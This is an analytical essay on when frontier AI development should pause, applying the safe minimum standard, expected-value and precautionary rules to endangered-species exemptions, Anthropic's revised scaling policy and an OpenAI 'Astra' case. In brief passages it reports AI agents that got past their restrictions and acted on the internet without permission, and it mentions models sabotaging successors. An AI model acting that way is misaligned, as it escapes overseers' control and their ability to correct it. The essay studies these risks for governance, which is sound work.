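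There is little evidence that protection had become too expensive. In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service found that the oil and gas programme was likely to jeopardise the endangered Rice's whale, mainly through ship strikes, but it also identified a way for the programme to continue without jeopardising the species. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026), an estimated 51 of the whales remained and companies had complied with the protective measures. Earthjustice, an environmental group that opposes the exemption, adds in *‘Extinction Committee’ Allows Oil Drillers to Ignore Species Protections* that regulators had denied no permits because of the Act. The exemption nevertheless covers all existing leases in the area and new ones issued through 2029, and a lease can run for 40 years.

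Kranz and her Harvard colleague Andrew Mergen write in *An Endangered Species Act Exemption Reveals Distrust of Process, Congress, and Courts* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026) that the meeting took 15 minutes and that the oil companies had not asked for the exemption. They see the exemption clause as a safety valve that the government has turned into "a blowout with no failsafe".

An exemption can also end a dispute over the evidence before it is resolved. In June, a federal judge ruled that the committee's decision had made a lawsuit over the 2025 analysis moot (Farah 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). Environmental groups have challenged the exemption in court, and House Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the protections (Wyner 2026, *Don’t let Trump and Big Oil wipe out endangered species*).

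Four cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the ordinary process seems to have been a real test. It led to one refusal, one exemption and one partial exemption that the applicant abandoned under legal challenge. In 1979 and 2026, people who wanted an exemption got it by going around that process. A more precise definition of intolerable cost would not have prevented either exemption. An AI rule would face similar pressure, because governments can easily connect a frontier model to national security.

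The Congressional Research Service explains that most reviews find either that a project does not threaten a species' survival or that an acceptable alternative exists, so the agency can go ahead without an exemption. The small number of applications therefore does not show that the process deters agencies from applying. For AI, a search for cheaper safeguards could likewise settle many disputes before anyone had to decide what cost was intolerable.

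### The British test of gross disproportion

The British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable" limits the cost of caution in another way. If a risk is above the unacceptable level of one in 10,000 a year, the operator normally has to reduce it or stop, whatever the cost. If the risk is below that level but above the broadly acceptable level of one in a million a year, the operator may refuse a further safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

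Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a one in 20,000 chance of dying in an accident there each year. A barrier would halve that risk for 20 years. On average it would prevent

1,000 × (1/40,000) × 20 = 0.5 deaths

If society values preventing a death at £2 million, the barrier's benefit is £1 million. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the barrier would be worth buying only if it cost less than that. If the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate when it exceeds five times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £5 million. The operator would have to install the barrier if it cost £3 million but could refuse if it cost £8 million.

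Bishop's rule and the British test both require protection even when it costs somewhat more than its measured benefits, and both leave someone to judge how much more is too much. But if the true risk from the plant were ten times lower, the most the operator would have to pay under the British test would fall from £5 million to £500,000, while Bishop's limit would stay the same.

The British test normally allows no cost exception for very high risks, those in its unacceptable band, whereas Bishop's rule lets an intolerable cost override any danger. The British test is therefore stricter about large, measurable risks, while Bishop's rule is stricter about possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. An AI regulator could reasonably use the British test for most cybercrime and Bishop's rule for engineered pandemics.

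### What delaying AI would cost

Delaying AI could lead to deaths as well as financial losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. He argues that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, could prevent many such deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. In his view, humanity resembles a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation.

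His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeded, their yearly risk of death would stay at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

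These limits compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the technology safer, the best delay is typically less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If the initial risk is low, launching as soon as possible is usually best. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

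A short delay can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year. If the launch risk is 10 percent, a year's delay improves people's chances of living to enjoy the benefits as long as it reduces that risk below about 9.3 percent. A three-month delay would only need to reduce it below about 9.8 percent.

The calculation is less favourable to waiting if it assumes a constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average. That rate is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, which is about three times the actual rate because most people now alive will die in old age. A year's delay would then have to reduce the risk to below about 7.7 percent.

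In his paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* stresses that the paper does not present this as the correct view overall. The choice matters a great deal because the case for the safe minimum standard rests partly on fairness to later generations. Bostrom notes that in earlier work that counted possible future people, he found that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

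People who stand to gain longer lives from superintelligence may still refuse the risk, so a higher average life expectancy does not show that they accept it. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he reaches 65.

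Delaying one model is also different from delaying superintelligence. If a three-month delay to one model postponed all the medical benefits by a week, up to 1.2 million more people could die. If researchers could do the same work with other models, the delay might cause no additional deaths. Losing 1.2 million lives would be a serious loss, and advocates of the standard should not dismiss it. But reducing the chance of human extinction by about 0.015 percentage points would save as many lives on average.

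The economic cost depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, the rate in Jones's illustration. A three-month delay would leave the economy about 2 percent smaller at any later date than it would have been without the delay, though it would still reach every level of income eventually. A one-year delay would leave it about 7 percent smaller, and a ten-year delay would leave it less than half the size. Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, so they could probably tolerate a three-month delay, but it is much harder to argue that they could tolerate a ten-year one.

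### Whose costs count

Bishop's exception refers to social costs, which can be very different from a company's own losses. Suppose a developer delays a model for three months and loses $5 billion in sales, but its customers spend $4 billion of that on similar services from other companies. Most of the developer's loss is then a transfer to other companies rather than a social cost. British regulators similarly disregard whether a particular operator can afford a safety measure.

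An official who looks only at a company's lost revenue can also underestimate the cost of delaying a model. If the model would speed up vaccine research, for example, patients around the world might gain far more than the developer could charge for it.

Companies can also create costs that make a delay harder to accept. A developer might borrow $50 billion to build data centres for a model it has not yet shown to be safe, then argue that a delay would bankrupt it. To prevent such arguments, the Endangered Species Act prohibits irreversible commitments while a project is under review. An AI rule could disregard losses from commitments that a company made after it knew its model might cross a threshold.

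A cost that a country can easily bear may be unbearable for a small group. Delaying a new model by three months might barely reduce national income but deprive some patients of their last chance of treatment. Before granting a general exception, officials could give approved hospitals restricted access or compensate the people who lose most. They should call the cost intolerable only if such alternatives fail.

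### Who should decide

Bishop called the choice of how much to give up for later generations "inherently a social decision". AI companies now largely make that decision themselves, as Anthropic does in its risk-benefit determinations.

| Possible decider | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company executives | They know the model well and can stop work quickly | Their company profits from an exception while outsiders share the risk |
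| Company board | It can overrule the executives | It relies on them for information and has a duty to the same company |
| Regulator | It can demand evidence and compare companies | It may lack expertise or give in to political pressure |
| Legislature | It can decide for the public what sacrifice to accept | It is slow and can grant an exemption for political reasons |

Executives should keep the power to halt a model, because a dangerous one may require a response within hours. Granting an exception to the standard is rarely so urgent, and the people who would profit from it are poorly placed to judge what society can bear. An independent board reduces this conflict of interest, but it cannot speak for the public either.

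Elected legislators have the best claim to set the overall limit. Kranz and Mergen argue in the Yale Journal on Regulation that the Tellico Dam's exemption at least came from Congress, arguably the most accountable branch of government, after years of public debate. But legislators cannot examine every model, so a regulator or a special committee would have to apply their limit to particular cases.

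Some economists would give such decisions to the people most affected. *Getting the safe minimum standard to work in the real world* (Farmer, 2001) describes growing support for resolving unusual environmental disputes through local conventions of stakeholders, which bypass the usual institutions. Farmer warns that these conventions become hazardous when they are too detached from those institutions. For AI, choosing the participants would also be hard, since the people at risk live all over the world and many have not been born.

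The Endangered Species Committee avoids some of these problems because its members already hold public office and must normally consider a public record, but it is weakened by the president's power to appoint them. Its unanimous refusal to exempt the Tellico Dam suggests that such officials can still resist a project with strong political support, although the Gulf decision suggests that their judgement is of little use if another official can dictate the result. An AI committee would be better protected if some members had fixed terms and no minister could order it to grant an exception.

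### Fixing a cost limit in advance

A cost limit is easier to choose fairly before anyone knows which company will want an exception. Legislators could, for example, say that a delay is tolerable as long as it costs less than 1 percent of national income over a year. For that number to work, the law would also have to specify:

- **The comparison.** Officials would measure the cost against the best safe alternative, such as an older model or restricted access.
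- **The total.** The limit would cover all the delays in force that year, because many small costs can add up to a large one.
- **Losses other than money.** Deaths and untreated illness would need a separate limit, or a stated method for combining them with lost income.
- **The evidence.** Independent analysts would publish a range of estimates, and the law would say which end of the range counts.
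- **The vote.** The law would name the people who decide, the majority they need and the records they must publish.
- **The terms of an exception.** Each exception would cover one model for a limited time, and the developer would keep every safeguard it could still afford to use.
- **National security.** Officials could hear secret evidence in private, but they would apply the same test.

The outcome of many cases could depend on what evidence an exception requires. Suppose the estimated cost of a delay ranges from 0.5 to 2 percent of national income. If the whole range must lie above 1 percent, the delay continues. If a single estimate above 1 percent is enough, the developer can apply for an exception, and companies will have a strong reason to produce high estimates. Requiring the whole range to lie above 1 percent fits the standard better because it keeps protection as the default.

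If an exception lets a developer offer a model through its own servers, it can expire after six months and the developer can then withdraw the model. But a time limit is little use if the exception lets the developer publish the weights, because they can't be withdrawn and any damage could be permanent. The law should therefore require stronger evidence and a larger majority to allow publication than to allow access through the developer's servers.

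Any single threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could try to show that its delay cost 1.1 percent of national income instead of 0.9. Legislators could reduce this problem by using the threshold only to decide which cases deserve a hearing. A cost below 1 percent would never justify an exception, while a higher cost would start an extraordinary decision process in which the committee could still conclude that society should bear it.

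## Can a developer keep the standard when its competitors do not?

The safe minimum standard assumes a public authority that controls the whole resource. When a government closes a fishery, every boat stays in harbour and the fish can recover. If only one owner keeps his boat in, he loses his income and the others may catch the fish he left. Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced AI models, and no authority governs all of them. A legislature can therefore limit the cost of caution only for the developers it governs.

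The benefit of one developer pausing alone depends on how the developers' risks combine. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1 percent risk a year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, for example through a model that sabotages its successor. The total risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9 percent. If one developer pauses, the total falls to 3.9 percent, so the pause removes nearly all of that developer's contribution. But if the pause lets a careless rival take the lead, and the rival's risk doubles to 2 percent, the total returns to 4.9 percent.

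Misuse is different. If two companies offer models that would help an attacker equally, withdrawing one does not reduce the danger, because the attacker can use the other. The companies could remove the danger by withdrawing both.

A pause also costs a company more when it has a rival, since its customers may switch and never return. But lost market share is mostly not a social cost, so it does not make a pause intolerable under Bishop's exception. A better argument for continuing is that a pause may not prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.

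### How Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards fell short.

The commitment always had an escape clause. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, was broader and said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then invest significantly in making the case to the US government for action.

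Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on February 24 and dropped the commitment to pause. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

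Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. But it reversed the default for future ones. Under the old policy, the company started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

An appendix to the current version sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

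| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
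| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the change. One careless competitor is enough to release the company from the second commitment. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

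A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This gives people outside management a veto and makes it harder to use competitors as an excuse, though somebody still has to judge whether a report relies on marginal risk heavily enough to need approval.

### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

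Anthropic also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic concluded that such evidence was too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act, especially when American politicians were prioritizing competitiveness.

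Some of the old requirements may also have been impossible for one company to meet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old policy gave staff a reason to find that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because finding that it had could have forced a very costly pause. He also thinks that a pause by one company alone would look alarmist in the present political climate and encourage competitors. In his view, companies cannot predict well enough when a pause would help, and a rigid promise might cost them a great deal of money and add little safety.

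The point about pressure is persuasive, and it applies to any threshold with expensive consequences. But a company could also keep its commitment to pause and relieve the pressure by letting an independent body decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old commitment would have damaged its reputation, and keeping it would have credibly signaled danger, which might have moved others to act. They doubt a Risk Report that admits a high risk but still defends a release would have the same effect. Other companies might also copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports. Some people have lost trust in Anthropic because they thought the commitment was binding and the company never corrected them.

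They still came to approve of the change on balance, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway and they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They would have liked more commitments that would burden the company little and do not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models.

Much of the dispute is about whether competitors would follow a developer that paused. Suppose two companies can prevent an expected loss of $30 billion, but only if both pause, and each pause costs society $10 billion. If the second company follows the first, society gains 30 − 20 = $10 billion. If it does not, society loses $10 billion. Pausing first is worthwhile only if the other company is more likely than not to follow. Karnofsky thinks the chance is low, while critics of the change hope that a pause would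 raise that chance.

Events since then show that a developer can afford a short pause. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he called the delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would be longer if progress on safety was unsatisfactory. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day. Other factors may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not think the delay would ruin the company.

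Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached the point in its normal cycle when it would use its computers for later stages of training. Even if the delay was a real sacrifice, a six-week pause is weak evidence of whether a company could sustain a year-long one.

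### Marginal risk and the drifting baseline

A company that continues because its rivals do will usually appeal to marginal risk. Anthropic's policy describes this as arguing that its systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. The argument depends on treating those other risks as fixed. Suppose either of two companies' models would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by 1 percentage point, and offering both would raise it no further. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk while the other is available. If both accept this argument, the 1-point risk remains, even though withdrawing both models would remove it.

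The total can also rise with each release. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each allows itself to add 0.1 percentage points to the risk from its rival's latest model. The total added risk is 0.1 points after the first release, 0.2 after the second and 1 point after the tenth, which comes within two and a half years if each company releases two models a year. Every release passes the test, although the total added risk reaches ten times the limit for a single release. The same limit would have blocked the second model if the companies had measured from a fixed baseline, such as the tools available before the first release.

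Weak safeguards at one company can loosen the limits at others. If a competitor's model is poorly protected against misuse, the baseline risk is higher, and a more careful company can release a more dangerous model without appearing to add much risk.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this drift by requiring the company to acknowledge when the absolute risk from its models is significant, even if its own contribution is small. Readers could then see that risk rising from one report to the next. But without a maximum risk in the policy, the drift can continue even when readers see it.

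A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it can block a model that adds no further risk. A developer could choose between a fixed baseline and one that includes the risk from a competitor's model by asking whether the competitor's action can still be reversed. If the competitor has published its weights and people have copied them, nobody can remove that risk, so it belongs in the baseline. If the competitor offers the model only through its own servers, it could still withdraw the model, so counting that risk as unavoidable assumes that the companies will fail to agree.

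### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Countries that want to prevent a climate catastrophe also depend on one another's restraint. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem with groups of ten people who played for real money. Each player could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Players could propose a group target and pledge contributions beforehand, but the pledges were not binding.

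If everyone contributes 15 chips, each player spends €6 (10 chips at €0.10 and 5 at €1) and avoids the €15 loss. Holding back one expensive chip would save €1 but cause the catastrophe, so players have good reason to contribute if they expect the others to. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and the groups almost always suffered the catastrophe. Within that range, each extra chip pays every player €0.05 and reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, which is worth another €0.15 to each of them. The chip is therefore worth €2 to the group, which would do best to contribute all 200. But a player who contributes an expensive chip spends €1 and gets back only €0.20.

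In a 2014 study, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found a sharp dividing line. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrow and almost never did when it was wide. The payoffs in the first experiment suggest where such a line should fall. If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth contributing near the top of the range when

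15/w + 0.05 > 1

which means that w must be less than about 16. Better forecasts that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not be enough to make cooperation pay.

These results pose a difficulty for the safe minimum standard, because the uncertainty that gives developers a reason to stay well away from the threshold also makes rivals less willing to cooperate. If AI developers knew that one further step would cause a catastrophe, they would all have a strong selfish reason to stop. When each step only slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, a developer may take it and hope that others hold back.

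The experiments are still weak evidence about how AI developers would behave. Players risked small sums, had equal resources and could not win a market by defecting. AI companies may be more tempted to defect, and some of their leaders doubt that there is any catastrophe to avoid. But cooperation is easier for the companies in some ways, because they are few, deal with one another repeatedly and can let outsiders inspect their work. Another difference is that generous players could make up for a selfish one in the experiments, whereas a single reckless developer might cause an AI catastrophe however careful the others were.

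### Limits that bind everyone

Common minimum thresholds, such as the simulated cyberattack that Anterola and colleagues propose, would stop the drift by holding every company to the same test, regardless of what its competitors have released. A clear test also makes it easier to see which companies are keeping the agreement.

But agreeing on a line does not make the danger more certain. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also agree on a target, but those who did not know the threshold still failed to cooperate. With the payoffs above, each player gains €0.80 by holding back an expensive chip, so a fine of more than €0.80 would have made contributing worthwhile. Similarly, AI companies would need to lose more from breaking an agreement than they gain by getting ahead.

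OpenAI has proposed shared limits without such a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

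OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity. This is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier, so Kaplan's objections to loss also apply to perplexity.

Altman and Brockman's proposal is close to Ciriacy-Wantrup's original rule in that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future, and they mention no cost that would change this. They also argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". But according to Constantin, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until companies settle these points, each can support the proposal and continue developing AI.

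Governments could supply the missing enforcement, but the American state laws now in force let developers choose their own thresholds, so a company with looser ones keeps its advantage. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough". His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do at once.
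- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law, for instance, often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. By November he wanted legislation to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. Such a law would restrict all American developers at once, as closing a fishery restricts all boats.

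Critics distrust the people making these proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself. In June, Anthropic had also suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, loosely modeled on arms-control treaties. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). A leading company may well want rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason for a public authority to set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

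An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a three-month delay would use up a quarter to half of the longest leads he describes. A delay of several years would need Chinese cooperation and a way to verify it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good anyway. This seems sensible for short delays, which need no treaty, and it would give governments practice in checking compliance before they tried it across borders.

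### What each rule asks of one developer and of a group

The three rules give a lone developer different advice, and the advice changes when all developers act together.

| Rule | One developer alone | All developers together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-value rule | Pause if the risk removed, including any chance that others follow, is worth more than the cost | Choose the joint pause with the greatest net benefit |
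| Strong precautionary rule | Withhold the model until there is evidence that it is safe | Require the same evidence from everyone |
| Safe minimum standard | Prevent the irreversible losses within its own control, unless the social cost is intolerable | Stay out of the critical zone, unless the social cost is intolerable |

Under the expected-value rule, a company may have good reason to continue alone and equally good reason to support a joint pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60 percent if another company does, in which case stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. But the calculation is easy to skew. At most one of three companies can be the safest, yet if each believes that it is, all three will continue.

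A developer following the strong precautionary rule cannot cite a competitor's recklessness to justify going ahead, because that recklessness is no evidence that the developer's own model is safe. The rule is harder to apply if pausing would put a more dangerous company in the lead, since pausing might then cause grave harm too. Developers that pause together face this problem much less, because a joint pause does not give any of them the lead.

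Under the safe minimum standard, a competitor's carelessness does not excuse a developer from preventing the losses it can still prevent. The developer can keep its own weights private, which protects society as long as nobody has published an equivalent model. It can also audit its models for sabotage, which remains useful whatever its competitors do.

One company cannot stop AI research as a whole from becoming too fast to correct, but it can slow its own work, offer to stop if others do, and let outsiders check that it has stopped. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has taken a step in this direction and begun working with embedded evaluators, though he still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a company says that competition makes a pause too expensive, the standard gives governments a reason to impose the pause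 on its competitors as well, because a joint pause removes much of that expense. Governments could still refuse if the cost to society were intolerable.

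## The three rules applied to OpenAI's Astra model

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide how to continue developing Astra, an unreleased model that might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. The company had set a threshold for this ability and written down how it would respond if a model crossed it. But it had no figure for acceptable risk, so the expected-value rule, the precautionary rule and the safe minimum standard could each have led to a different decision.

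### What the threshold required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous cyber ability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

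If a model reaches Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified them. The framework separately requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, both during development and before release, but it doesn't specify how low the probability must be. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework.

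OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI makes no exception for high costs, but it may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

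### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI paused work twice in 2026, each time after models it was testing got past their restrictions and acted on the internet without permission. The first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). That pause therefore began before the company reached any conclusion about Astra's threshold.

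That conclusion came on the night of August 6. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the others continue.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on that date, as were a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation tasks. The company restarted the large run on August 28.

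On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. The same post concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for it to be released.

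OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited group of organisations got it first, and paying users and developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, 17 days after the release. OpenAI reported that an assumption in its safety case had failed, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the affected training run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, announcing this decision on September 25, according to Kahn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the end of this pause to October 1. On October 23, the company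 announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### A clause for each rule

Each column below is a clause that OpenAI's framework might have contained if OpenAI had followed one rule throughout. The expected-value and precautionary rules do not specify who decides, so their clauses here give the decision to a regulator.

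| | Expected-value rule | Strong precautionary rule | Safe minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If (trigger) | Tests leave a chance of Critical ability that is large enough to affect the decision | Tests cannot rule out Critical ability | Tests cannot rule out Critical ability, and there is a plausible account of how it could cause an irreversible loss |
| Required evidence | Estimates of the risk with and without a delay, the possible loss and the benefits forgone | A safety case from the developer showing that the risk is below a set limit | Evidence from the developer that its safeguards keep the model out of the critical zone |
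| Then (response) | Choose the option with the best expected result: release, restricted access or delay | Stop development and withhold the model until the evidence is sufficient | Adopt the cheapest safeguards that keep the model out of the critical zone, and delay until they work |
| Unless (exception) | None, because the calculation already includes the costs | None for cost | The cost to society is intolerable |
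| Decider | A regulator, using estimates from outside the company | A regulator, judging the developer's safety case | Executives may stop work, but only a public committee may grant the exception |

The safe minimum standard has the narrowest trigger of the three rules. It applies only to irreversible losses, whereas OpenAI's framework covers harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so a sudden loss qualifies even if people can later repair the damage. If Astra's worst effect were $200 billion in stolen money and ruined computers, the framework would apply but the standard would not. The framework also mentions attacks on military and industrial systems and on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Such attacks could kill people or let thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, and neither loss is reversible, so the standard's clause would have applied in August.

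### The August decision in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Let C be the cost to society of delaying Astra, L the loss that the delay might prevent, and p the amount by which the delay reduces the probability of that loss. On expected value, the delay is worthwhile if

p × L > C

If C is $2 billion and L is $200 billion, the break-even value of p is 2/200, or 1 percent.

This is the reduction in risk, not the total risk. If continuing at once carries a 3% risk and continuing after the delay carries a 2.5% risk, the delay is worth only 0.5% × $200 billion = $1 billion, which is less than it costs. However dangerous the model is, the delay passes the test only if engineers use the time to make the model safer.

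The next table varies the figures, assuming that the loss is irreversible, that the developer has not yet shown the model to be safe, and that society finds any cost above $300 billion (about 1 percent of annual US GDP) intolerable.

| Cost of delay | Possible loss | Risk removed | Expected benefit of delay | Expected-value rule | Strong precautionary rule | Safe minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
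| $2 billion | $200 billion | 3% | $6 billion | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| $2 billion | $200 billion | 0.2% | $0.4 billion | Continue | Delay | Delay |
| $2 billion | $2 trillion | 0.2% | $4 billion | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| $20 billion | $200 billion | 3% | $6 billion | Continue | Delay | Delay |
| $400 billion | $2 trillion | 3% | $60 billion | Continue | Delay | May continue |
| $400 billion | $20 trillion | 3% | $600 billion | Delay | Delay | May continue |

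All three rules favour a delay when it costs less than its expected benefit and society can bear the cost. They also favour continuing if good tests rule out the dangerous ability, because then neither the precautionary rule nor the safe minimum standard applies.

If a delay costs $2 billion and the possible loss is $200 billion, the expected-value rule recommends a delay when p is 3 percent but not when it is 0.2 percent. Nobody could have known which figure was closer for Astra in August, since OpenAI's evaluators had only just concluded that they could not rule the ability out. The other two rules recommend a delay at either figure. Minimax regret would too, because the delay costs less than half the possible loss.

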